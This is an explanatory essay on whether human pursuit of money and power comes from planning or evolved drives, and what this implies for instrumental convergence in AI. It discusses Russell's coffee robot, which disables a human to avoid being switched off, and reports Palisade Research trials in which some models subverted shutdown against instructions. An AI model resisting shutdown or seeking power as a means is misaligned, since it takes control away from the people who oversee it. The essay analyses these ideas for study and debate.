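# Do people pursue money, power and knowledge by planning or from evolved drives, and what follows for AI?

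## What is the dispute, and why does it bear on AI?

People who have very different goals mostly want money, power and knowledge as well. They may work out that these things are useful, or natural selection may have given them a liking for such things that doesn't depend on reasoning. Which explanation is right matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people are the most familiar example of intelligent agents pursuing money and power, and it is natural to reason from them when guessing what very capable AI systems will do.

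Take a doctor, a missionary and a gambler who would all like more money. The doctor wants to open a clinic, the missionary wants to print Bibles, and the gambler wants a seat at a table with higher stakes. On the first explanation, those are their real reasons. Each has a picture of the world in which money leads to the thing they want, and if a donor offered the doctor a clinic for nothing, much of the doctor's interest in money would go. On the second explanation, all three have inherited an appetite for having more, and the clinic, the Bibles and the stakes are what they mention when somebody asks. This doctor would go on wanting money after the clinic opened. (Money is far too recent for natural selection to have built a desire for it in particular, so the appetite would have to be for something older, such as stores of food or rank, with money standing in for it.)

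People want a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps them reach another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for the doctor in the first story and a final goal for a miser. *Generic means* are things useful for a wide range of goals, here money, power and knowledge. Power is the ability to determine what happens, including what other people do. *Planning*, or means-end reasoning, is choosing an action because one predicts, from one's picture of the world, that it will lead to something one wants. An *evolved drive* is a desire that natural selection built in, and people feel it whether or not they see what it is good for. *Learned value* is the pull that a thing acquires through repeated pairing with reward. It can look just like a drive from outside, since it can outlast the thing's usefulness, but natural selection did not build it in.

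Showing that a desire evolved does not show that nobody reasons their way to it. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished between two kinds of cause, and *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway*, a paper on the psychology of exercise, explains the distinction as the difference between asking how a behaviour occurs and asking why. The *proximate* cause is the biological or psychological mechanism that controls the behaviour here and now. The *ultimate* cause is the function that made natural selection favour it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. The ultimate cause is that animals which swallowed poisonous fruit tended to die. The proximate cause is that the berry tastes foul, and the animal doesn't need to know anything about poison. Some biologists think Mayr's distinction is no longer useful, because what organisms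 do also changes the conditions under which selection acts on them. But according to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, both sides agree that the two kinds of explanation should be kept separate.

The dispute is about what directly causes people to seek money and power. The capacity to plan evolved too, so "evolution made us want power" can mean either that selection produced a desire for power, or that it produced an ability to plan, which people then used to discover what power is good for. The human case is a poor guide to AI only if the first meaning is correct.

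### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting oneself and acquiring resources. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he reasons that the robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will act to stay on. It will also try to get space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal. A later text on his website, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a motive to rob banks.

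The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it *instrumental convergence*. He argues that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking and information, better technology, and resources. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so his thesis is about agents that plan.

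Omohundro's word "drive" is confusing here because he uses it for goals that a planner arrives at by reasoning. Bostrom objected to the word for a similar reason, pointing out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

There is a step inside Bostrom's wording that deserves a second look. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals does not chase a means to one of them at any price. (Formal work has not settled the matter either: Tarsney (2025),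 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in the convergence claim but possibly limited predictive use.)

### The argument from the human case

Omohundro and Bostrom argue mainly from what goals require, and they could have done so without mentioning people. The human case comes in as reassurance that real minds behave this way. Omohundro himself calls self-improvement "a force of nature" and offers as an example the human self-improvement industry, which he put at $8 billion. Most people have at some time saved money for a purpose, and it seems obvious that a cleverer mind would do the same thing better. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

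1. People with very different final goals converge on money, power and knowledge.
2. They do so by planning: they see that these things will help them get what they want.
3. Capable AI systems will plan.
4. So capable AI systems with very different final goals will converge on money, power and knowledge too.

**The dispute is over premise 2.** If it is true, the doctor, the missionary and the gambler reached the same conclusion about money separately, from different goals. Their agreement is then roughly three independent pieces of evidence, and an AI that plans would probably reach that conclusion too. If all three inherited the same appetite for acquiring things from common ancestors, their agreement is only one piece of evidence. It shows that acquisitiveness was an advantage in the conditions those ancestors lived in, but not that a mind without the appetite would reason its way to the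 same conclusion.

The premise could also be true of some wants and false of others, or partly true of one want in one person. Bostrom, for example, writes that people gather far more wealth than they need to live, partly for comfort and in large part for social reasons: status, mates, friends and influence. That sounds like planning, with wealth as the means, but it doesn't explain why people want status in the first place.

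Humanity's dominance of the planet doesn't settle the question either. No one planned it over centuries. It was enough for many individuals to make a slightly better tool or explore a little further, and either short-range desires or foresight could have led them to do so.

Premise 1 is defensible only in a modest form. Thorstad grants that most people pursue some money and influence, but says that far fewer pursue great power when it would seriously harm others, and that hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people would find the prospect unattractive even if they expected to succeed. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responds to Geoffrey Hinton's claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it has to survive.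 She says that a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the resources in the world. Both points are reasons not to predict limitless accumulation from human behaviour, but neither explains why people accumulate as much as they do.

If premise 2 is false, this one argument fails, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning still stands. Joe Carlsmith makes roughly this reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) to the objection that human power-seeking comes from a particular evolutionary history, or from culture and the economic system, which AI systems will not share. Some versions of the objection, he says, neglect the convergence argument, and some ways of training AI resemble evolution anyway. He sees more merit in the version that says evolution was not aimed at preventing power-seeking, whereas engineers can aim to prevent it in AI systems and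 may find that it isn't so hard.

### The exchange of 2019

Several prominent AI researchers debated this publicly in 2019, after Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. Zador and LeCun wrote that people conflate intelligence with the drive for dominance, meaning rank won by force or threat, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win such rank. They wrote that intelligence by itself does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They also argued that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never passed through natural selection.

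Zador and LeCun support their view by comparing animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. The elephants suggest that intelligence is not enough to make an animal seek dominance. They are weaker evidence about planning because, as Zador and LeCun themselves note, only the strongest males get to mate. Males therefore have more to gain from fighting, and a male that planned would also have a reason to fight. In addition, showing that natural selection is one source of the wish to survive does not show that it is the only source.

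The computer scientist Stuart Russell targeted that gap with a toy problem in the Facebook discussion that followed, which survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no survival instinct and no desire for power. Let *R* be the reward for fetching the coffee, *p* the probability that the human switches the robot off first, and *c* the reward it loses by pressing. If the robot leaves the button alone, it can expect (1 − *p*)*R*. If it presses, it gets *R* − *c*. Pressing is better whenever *pR* is greater than *c*, and in Russell's example *c* is zero, so any *p* above zero is enough.

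LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only to a fantasy world where people able to build superintelligent machines are foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Designers, he said, would put safeguard terms into the objective and keep a way of adding more, much as education and law adjust what people want. If that failed, people could physically attack the machine, or build a second machine solely to stop it, and he expected the second machine to win. Zador added that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation. The safeguards and the retaliation both raise *c* in the sum above, but neither addresses Russell's point that the task alone can give a robot a motive to stay on.

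Russell answered that designers get objectives wrong all the time, and gave LeCun's employer, Facebook, as an example. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, which Facebook had put into a system connected to billions of people. By then the discussion was mostly about engineering, and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summed up the disagreement as one about whether people can solve the problem of misaligned objectives.

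LeCun made one claim in the exchange that bears directly on premise 2. He wrote that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, because otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would show domination behaviour. The general claim may be right, but orangutans are weak evidence for it. An animal that lives alone has few others to dominate and little to gain by it, so a planner in its position would not try to dominate either.

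### The sceptical side since then

The view that a drive to dominate needs an evolutionary history still has defenders. Heylighen argues that living things must maintain themselves or die, so natural selection has given them internal drives that steer them away from danger, such as a taste that makes them reject a harmful berry. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, produce outputs for others and take their goals from users' prompts, so on his account they lack any intrinsic motive for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources. This argument addresses only inherited drives, which Russell's robot did not have, so Heylighen needs a second one. He argues that the real world contains so many interacting possibilities that no physical computer could work out what maximises a realistic measure of value. This is an objection to a perfect maximiser, but a weaker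 one to ordinary planning, since a doctor can save for a clinic without evaluating every possible future.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the charge of projection more bluntly in an essay for Human Progress. He argues that people are evolved creatures whose goals persist from one situation to the next, and that they imagine machines must be the same. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. Designers can make an AI system's goals conditional and limited in time, so that it pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

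Boudry also wrote that current language models are completely indifferent to shutdown, and readers of the Human Progress newsletter objected. They cited Palisade Research, which ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that several sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Boudry replied that the behaviour changes with the wording of the prompt and looks like role-play rather than a lasting wish to stay alive. He is probably right that the tests reveal no such wish, but instrumental convergence does not require one. A system that avoids shutdown only while its task is unfinished is doing what Russell's coffee robot does, although the sensitivity to wording makes it hard to tell whether planning produced the behaviour.

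### Three ways an AI system could come to hold power

An AI system might pursue power as a means to something else. This possibility has received most of the attention, and it is the one the human case supports if premise 2 is true. The system would have to plan, and its final goals would have to be large enough to make power worth pursuing.

A system might also want power for its own sake, which would be the counterpart of an evolved drive. This desire could arise without much foresight, for instance if training kept rewarding the system for gathering resources until gathering them became a goal in itself.

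A system might also gain power without aiming at it, because people hand it over. A program that trades shares extremely well could acquire great influence over an economy without representing how its trades affect anyone. We can't learn about that case from the doctor, the missionary and the gambler, whichever explanation of them is right.

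## How could we tell a plan from a drive?

If the clinic opens and the doctor still wants more money, planning for the clinic can't have been the whole reason. The rest of the wish could come from three other sources. One is an evolved drive. Another is learned value, since years of earning money and enjoying what it bought may have made money attractive in itself. The third is a norm taken over from other people. The doctor may have grown up among people who admire the rich and picked up their standard without working out what it is for.

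Norms are easy to confuse with planning. A man who saves only because his neighbours despise spendthrifts is planning, since he saves to keep their good opinion and would stop if they moved away. A norm is a separate source of the behaviour only when someone sees saving as the proper way to live and would keep doing it with nobody watching.

### How a means becomes an end

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic description of learned value in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is in itself no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it buys, and through that association many come to want it for itself. His evidence is that the wish to have money is often stronger than the wish to spend it, and keeps growing as the wants money could satisfy fade.

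Mill treated power and fame a little differently from money, because each brings some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural. But he thought that power attracts people mainly because it helps them get everything else they want, and that its association with those other wishes makes the desire for it so intense. So his account of this one desire already included something like a drive, a plan and a learned value.

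(Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to say that the miser wants money as a *part* of happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, accused him of contradicting himself. That is a problem for Mill's ethics, but the observation about misers survives it.)

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned the observation into a general principle. A motive is functionally autonomous when it grew out of an earlier motive but no longer depends on it. Allport imagines a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, is now a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. Most of his human examples are similarly informal, but he also cites experiments on rats. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it when full, and rats that had learned a long, difficult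 path to food kept using it for a while even after learning a short, easy one.

William McDougall, who traced all motives to a few instincts, objected that if practice turns a means into a drive, the skills people practise most should drive them hardest, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim. He replied that a skill stops driving people once they have perfected it, while lasting interests such as art or science keep driving them because nobody finishes them. The pursuit of money fits that description rather well, since people can always try to get more.

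### A cancelled token

Research on reinforcement learning offers a more exact version of the contrast between planning and learned value. A *model-based* learner learns what each action leads to and uses this to compare its options before it acts. A *model-free* learner stores only a value for each action, based on how much reward the action has brought so far. According to *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, the model-based method is slow and takes a lot of computation, but it can use news about a change immediately. The model-free method is fast and takes little computation, but it discards information about what the reward was. People and other animals probably use a mixture of the two.

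The usual rule for updating a stored value, as *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains it, is to add a fraction of the prediction error, meaning the difference between what the learner got and what it expected:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward − old value)

Here *α* is the learning rate. Suppose a token has always bought goods worth 10, and the issuer cancels it. A planner who hears the news immediately values the token at 0. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.2 who hears it still values the token at 10, because only experience changes the stored number. After one failed trade the value is 10 + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 8. After *n* failed trades it is 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 3.3 after five and drops below 1 only after eleven. An agent that wants tokens for their own sake still values the token at 10, however many trades fail. Someone who collects tokens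 because it is the custom will continue as long as the custom lasts.

On the day of the announcement, the model-free learner and the agent that loves tokens behave identically. An observer can tell them apart only by watching them through several failed trades, but a miser who never spends never has the disappointing experience that would correct the stored value. A functionally autonomous motive of Allport's kind is even harder to recognise, because the value would stay at 10 even though nobody was born with the motive.

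### Making the outcome worthless

Cancelling the token is a case of *outcome devaluation*, in which an experimenter makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the behaviour that led to it stops. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness (described in Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). In the experimental group this was the food the lever had produced, and in the control group it was the free food. When the rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing, the experimental group pressed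 less than the control group.

The experiment needed a control group because illness might make any rat press less. Both groups had learned to dislike a food about equally strongly, so the difference in pressing must come from which food they disliked. If the lever had still produced food during the test, the rats could have tasted it, found it disgusting and learned to press less, which a model-free learner can also do. Without the food, they had to combine their knowledge of what the lever used to produce with their new dislike of it.

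Rats don't always adjust like this. After long training they often keep pressing for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit. But long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats whose food depended on the number of presses remained sensitive to the outcome, and if anything became more so.

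Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to produce such habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. The students with more practice were no more inclined to keep pressing the useless pedal than those with less practice.

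Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, ran a version with money. Their 107 participants pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which added equally to their pay. After either one or three days of training, they read a message saying that gold would now reduce their pay. Both groups pressed much less for gold, and the longer training did not make their pressing more habitual. A minority of 36 adjusted less than the others, but they also rated the gold as less unpleasant, and some had probably misunderstood the message.

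Earlier experiments had used food. Participants ate one snack until they were full, and many went on pressing the key for it, which some researchers took as evidence of habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that these people may have wanted the snack for later. If so, the snack still had value to them, and they were pressing the key as part of a plan rather than out of habit.

That difficulty is much worse with money and power than with snacks, because money and power serve many ends. If one end loses its value, a person who keeps accumulating may simply be pursuing another. A proper devaluation would have to make the money useless for everything, as cancelling the token does. I doubt anyone could do the same to power in an experiment.

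One result is also stronger evidence than the other. Turner and Balleine (2023) note in *Stimulus control of habits* that if behaviour changes when the outcome's value changes, that is positive evidence that the outcome was guiding it. If behaviour doesn't change, the animal may have a habit, but it may also be confused, or less able to pursue a goal because of some impairment.

### Five other tests

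Outcome devaluation is the best-controlled test, but researchers can't apply it to everything people want. The table shows what we would expect to see if each source acted alone.

| Test | Planning | Evolved drive | Learned value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing becomes worthless | The want stops on hearing the news | The want continues | The want usually fades with repeated disappointment | The want lasts as long as the custom |
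| The person reaches the end by another route | The want stops, unless the thing has other uses | The want continues, or pauses as hunger does | The want continues for a time | The want continues |
| A new means appears | The person adopts it on learning that it works | Little interest, unless it resembles the old object | Interest grows slowly with reward | The person adopts it when others do |
| Age of first appearance | After the ability to plan | Possibly before it | After enough rewarded experience | After contact with the custom |
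| Related species | Only in species that can plan | Likely in close relatives | Wherever similar rewards occur | Only where animals copy one another |
| Pursuing it damages other goals | The person stops on seeing the damage | The want can continue | The want can continue | The want can continue |

Whether people stop seeking money once they have what they wanted it for doesn't by itself show whether they were following a plan or a drive. If a donor gives a clinic to a doctor who wanted money to build one, the doctor may stop wanting money because the plan is complete. But an evolved drive can also subside once it is satisfied, as hunger does after a meal. A doctor with a plan might also keep seeking money, to pay for another clinic or a pension. It would be more informative to find someone who keeps accumulating money with no further use in view, but that is difficult to establish from outside.

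**Quick uptake of new means.** Suppose the issuer replaces the cancelled token with a new one, also worth 10. The planner values it at 10 as soon as the news arrives. The model-free learner first values it at 0, then at 2 after one successful trade, and still only at about 6.7 after five. Fast uptake is evidence against slow learning from one's own rewards, and against a drive aimed at that particular object, since nobody can have evolved a drive for a token that has just been issued. It doesn't rule out copying, since people may accept the new token only because everybody around them does.

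**Appearance before the ability to plan.** If small children want something before they can plan for it, planning did not create the want. The want may still be learned rather than evolved, since children also learn from reward. A want that appears later is only weak evidence of planning, because evolved drives can also start late, as sexual desire does at puberty. An adult may also have good reasons to keep a want that began without any, so evidence from children doesn't settle what sustains it decades later.

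**Presence in related species.** People and chimpanzees may share a want because both inherited it from a common ancestor, or because both inherited an ability to learn from reward, which produces similar wants in similar surroundings. The lack of a want in a related species is no easier to interpret, as LeCun's example of the solitary orangutans showed.

One test is **whether people persist when it harms their other goals**. Allport describes a businessman, long since financially secure, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty to carry on his plans. If he wants money only for comfort and security, and can see what is happening, planning should make him stop. Such persistence is good evidence against planning, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three sources. Allport also describes a woman who did not want her child. She looks after it at first from fear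 of the law and the neighbours, then comes to love it, and stands by it even when the grown child is a criminal who drains her resources. Allport counted this love as acquired, but a biologist could just as well call it an evolved attachment that caring for a child brings out, and her persistence would look the same either way.

The businessman's continued work may not even be evidence that he wants anything. Mill observed that people sometimes keep doing things from habit after they have stopped desiring them. The businessman might still go to the office because he always has.

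### When a drive sets the end and planning finds the route

Planning starts from something a person already wants, so it can't produce the first want. A doctor may want money to open a clinic, and want the clinic to make patients healthy, but the chain has to end with something the doctor wants for its own sake. A hungry traveller who looks up a restaurant on a map is planning how to satisfy an evolved drive.

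Most human power-seeking could be of this mixed kind. A politician might have an evolved desire for other people's deference, see that ministers get a lot of it, and decide to become one. If ministers lost their prestige, this politician would lose interest in the job and look for another route to deference, as a planner should. But the desire for deference would remain, even if deference no longer brought anything else. A researcher who tested only one of these desires would report a plan if it was the wish for office and a drive if it was the wish for deference. Bostrom's remark about the social reasons for gathering wealth suggests the same structure for money.

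Even in rats, the same test can give different results for two steps in a single sequence. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Some rats got the lithium chloride injection straight after drinking, and others got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness cut back on the first action as well.

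Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two steps. The step nearest the reward depends partly on a Pavlovian process, an automatic response to things associated with the reward. The earlier step depends on how good the reward was when the rat last tasted it. This makes the devaluation test weaker evidence of planning, since a rat can do the last step less for another reason. The first experiment had only eight rats in each group, and pulling a chain is very different from running for office. But if two actions a few seconds apart can have different explanations, so can the many actions that make up a career.

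So we should ask "plan or drive?" about each link in the chain, and the answers matter for premise 2, the claim that people converge on money, power and knowledge by planning. The doctor, the missionary and the gambler might all have reasoned their way to money and still not provide three independent pieces of evidence. If each ultimately wants other people's esteem, they have planned well from the same goal. Their agreement would be good evidence that planners who want esteem will seek money, but much weaker evidence about planners who want something else.

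## Why would natural selection install a desire for a means?

A separate desire for esteem, or for stores of food, is an odd thing for natural selection to produce, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. A creature that wanted only descendants and planned perfectly would store food, seek rank and gather information whenever these helped, and stop when they didn't. It would not need a separate desire for any of them.

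In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why people like food for itself, when they could care only about having children and treat food as a means to that. People clearly care about more than having children. Birth rates fell as incomes rose in modern times, and Rayo and Robson take this as strong evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things.

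Part of the answer is that organisms run the programs they inherited and don't pursue evolution's "goal" as their own. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue this in *The Past Explains the Present*, and the wiki page *Adaptation Executors* quotes their best-known statement of it, that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

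Tooby and Cosmides give the example of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups and later showed no sexual interest in each other. They attribute this to an inherited mechanism that dampens sexual interest in anyone a person lived with in early childhood. Among our ancestors those companions were mostly siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding, but in the kibbutzim it put people off suitable partners.

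This shows that people don't pursue reproduction as such, but they may still plan. A chess program also only executes instructions, and those instructions make it look ahead. We still need to explain why selection would give a creature a desire for a particular means instead of leaving the creature to find that means by planning.

### Storing food for the winter

Suppose storing food uses 1 unit of energy now and returns 5 units ten steps later, in winter. A creature that looks only five steps ahead counts the loss but not the gain, so it doesn't store food. If it also gets an inner reward worth 2 units for storing, it counts −1 + 2 = 1 and stores food, even though it still can't foresee winter. A creature that looks ten steps ahead counts −1 + 5 = 4 and stores food without any inner reward.

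Then abolish winter, and let both creatures know.

| Creature | Winter comes | Winter abolished |
|---|---|---|
| Looks five steps ahead | −1, doesn't store | −1, doesn't store |
| Looks five steps ahead, inner reward of 2 | +1, stores | +1, still stores |
| Looks ten steps ahead | +4, stores | −1, stops |

The driven creature now loses 1 every time it stores, and feels as good about it as before. This is outcome devaluation again, and anyone who had watched the two creatures only in normal years could not have told them apart. (Food-storing birds look like a natural case of one or the other, and experimenters have tried to find out which.)

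The planner needs patience as well as foresight. If it discounts the future by 15% a step, the 5 is worth 5 × 0.85¹⁰ to it today, or about 0.98, which is less than it gives up to get the 5. So an impatient planner would starve without a drive, even if it knew all about winter.

The size of the inner reward matters too. Suppose the effort of storing varies from day to day. Storing is worthwhile whenever the effort is less than 5, but the short-sighted creature with a reward of 2 stores only when the effort is less than 2, so it misses many good chances. Its best reward would be 5, the whole yield that it fails to foresee. A creature that expected a yield of 3 would do best with a reward of 2. A creature that foresaw the whole yield would do best with no reward, because a reward of 2 would make it store on days when the effort was 6. On this reasoning, a useful inner reward makes up the difference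 between what an act is worth and what the creature thinks it is worth.

### Desires as corrections

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, turned that idea into a general model. A creature has one decision to make, whether to eat something or leave it. Eating leads to success, meaning survival long enough to reproduce, with probability *p*, and leaving it leads to success with probability *q*. The creature doesn't know these numbers. It gets a noisy signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is far more reliable than the other. Success is worth 1 to it, and the act of eating brings an extra pleasure *y*. So it eats whenever

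*y* + (estimate of *p* − estimate of *q*) > 0

The creature has the best chance of success with the *y* that makes it undecided exactly when the two options really are equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in the cases where it is undecided, the best *y* is zero, and it should eat only because it understands that eating keeps it alive. If its estimates are wrong in those cases, it does better with a nonzero *y*, which is a liking or dislike for the act itself.

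In one of the paper's examples, the creature sees *p* perfectly, and *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. The true *q* is always ⅓, but the creature's impression of *q* is pure noise, also anywhere from 0 to 1, so on average it thinks leaving the food is safer than it is. The best *y* is ⅓. With no pleasure in eating, the creature succeeds 50% of the time. The pleasure raises this to about 52.5%, which is a little under half of the improvement that perfect knowledge would bring, to about 55.6%.

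Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shaped the creature's desires instead of improving its beliefs because tastes are much easier to inherit than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right degree of liking, even if carrots affect reproduction in complicated ways. An animal born knowing about vitamin A and its effects on the body would need a vast number of separate lucky mutations and a bigger brain, which uses more energy. It couldn't learn the facts in time either, since no animal lives long enough to discover by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births.

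That reply is plausible, but it means the model assumes the crucial limitation and then works out its effects. A real animal surely doesn't use a single rule for all its evidence, but the result only requires that its rules be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets.

The same model can explain why people find nuts hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. If a creature's beliefs are more reliable in one setting than another, it does better with a desire whose strength varies with the setting. Someone planning a hunt may have good information about the dangers, while someone looking at a steak may be wrong to think that food will always be plentiful. That person does better if a steak in view is especially hard to refuse. An ideal planner would value the nuts equally in both places, so a desire that grows stronger at the sight of its object probably isn't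 the product of planning alone.

### Too few children to learn from

A second limitation concerns learning. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considered a bandit problem, in which a creature must choose repeatedly among options without knowing the odds of each, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. He found that a creature with a utility function based on expected offspring can adapt quickly to whatever the odds are, and that it needs only a simple rule of thumb to do so, with no beliefs about probabilities.

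Samuelson and Swinkels point out why such a creature should take its feedback from something other than births. A person has a few children in a lifetime but eats about a thousand meals a year, so anyone who judged foods by counting children would have almost no data. Someone who enjoys certain nutrients gets feedback at every meal and can learn within weeks which local plants and animals are worth the effort.

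Rayo and Robson combine inherited desire with individual planning. They describe nature as an employer who designs its worker's tastes, a metaphor for a long process of trial and error. Food helped in every generation, so selection could build in a liking for it. The location of food changes too fast for selection to track, so the individual has to find it. They assume that individuals don't know the long-run facts, and that desires can't be adjusted in detail to every local circumstance. Under some further mathematical conditions (for instance, that better circumstances increase the return on every kind of effort), they prove that a fairly simple set of desires leads the individual to the best choice anyone could make knowing both the long-run facts and the local circumstances. The individual wants offspring, plus certain other things for their own sake, and plans how to get them.

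In Rayo and Robson's model, people have evolved desires for certain ends and plan how to reach them, like a politician who wants deference and works out that becoming a minister would bring it. Neither the desires nor the planning would be enough alone. Rayo and Robson count food, sex and prestige among the ends, and money as only a means.

Even so, the desires that result may serve reproduction better than they serve the person. Psychologists report that people choose based on how much satisfaction they expect, and that they routinely get less. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that this gap may itself solve an evolutionary design problem. If they are right, the doctor who becomes rich, feels no happier and keeps on earning is behaving as we might expect of someone with an evolved drive.

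All these economic models describe the desires that would be best under certain limits, then assume that selection produced them. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticised Robson's scenarios for ignoring relevant ideas from other work on evolution, which in his view lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The models are best taken as showing that a desire for a means can be advantageous, and under what conditions. They don't establish that any particular human desire arose this way.

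### A search through 54,000 reward functions

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. They gave the same creature many different sets of inner rewards, ran its whole life under each, and checked which set led it to eat the most. The amount eaten stood in for the number of offspring, and the simulation did not include mutation or breeding.

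In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the creature lived on a small grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the creature ate it immediately after opening the box. The creature was a model-free learner, so it didn't plan. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of its 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one made eating rewarding and, while the creature was hungry, made opening a box less unpleasant than doing anything else. Creatures with this reward opened the boxes repeatedly while they were still empty, which looks like play. When the food arrived, they already knew how to reach and open the boxes, and they ate more over their lives than creatures rewarded only for eating.

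More of this inner reward was not always better. Under some other reward functions, the creature kept the boxes open even more of the time but ate less as a result.

The second experiment matters more here because the creature was a planner. It lived in a maze of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and it couldn't see the new worm until it got there. At every step it worked out the best plan according to its model of the world, but that model didn't include where it had just looked, so it kept expecting food wherever it had once found some.

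When this planner was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. A creature that moved at random ate about 60. When the planner was also rewarded for doing things it hadn't done recently, a simple form of curiosity, it ate about 409. The best combination of the two rewards weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

So a planner still needs drives when its model of the world is bad enough. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. Their result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, though. They chose novelty as the one extra reward to try because they expected it to help, and they built the planner with the very defect that a reward for novelty makes up for. A planner that remembered which corridors it had just checked should be able to find the worms without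 that reward.

### Learning before planning

Some writers on AI alignment suggest that drives like curiosity date from a very long period when our ancestors learned by reinforcement but couldn't yet plan. An animal that only repeats what has been rewarded can't see that information might be useful later, so it has to find exploring rewarding in itself. On this account, the reward stayed after planning evolved, so people have a separate curiosity drive, whereas a pure planner would look for whatever information served its other goals.

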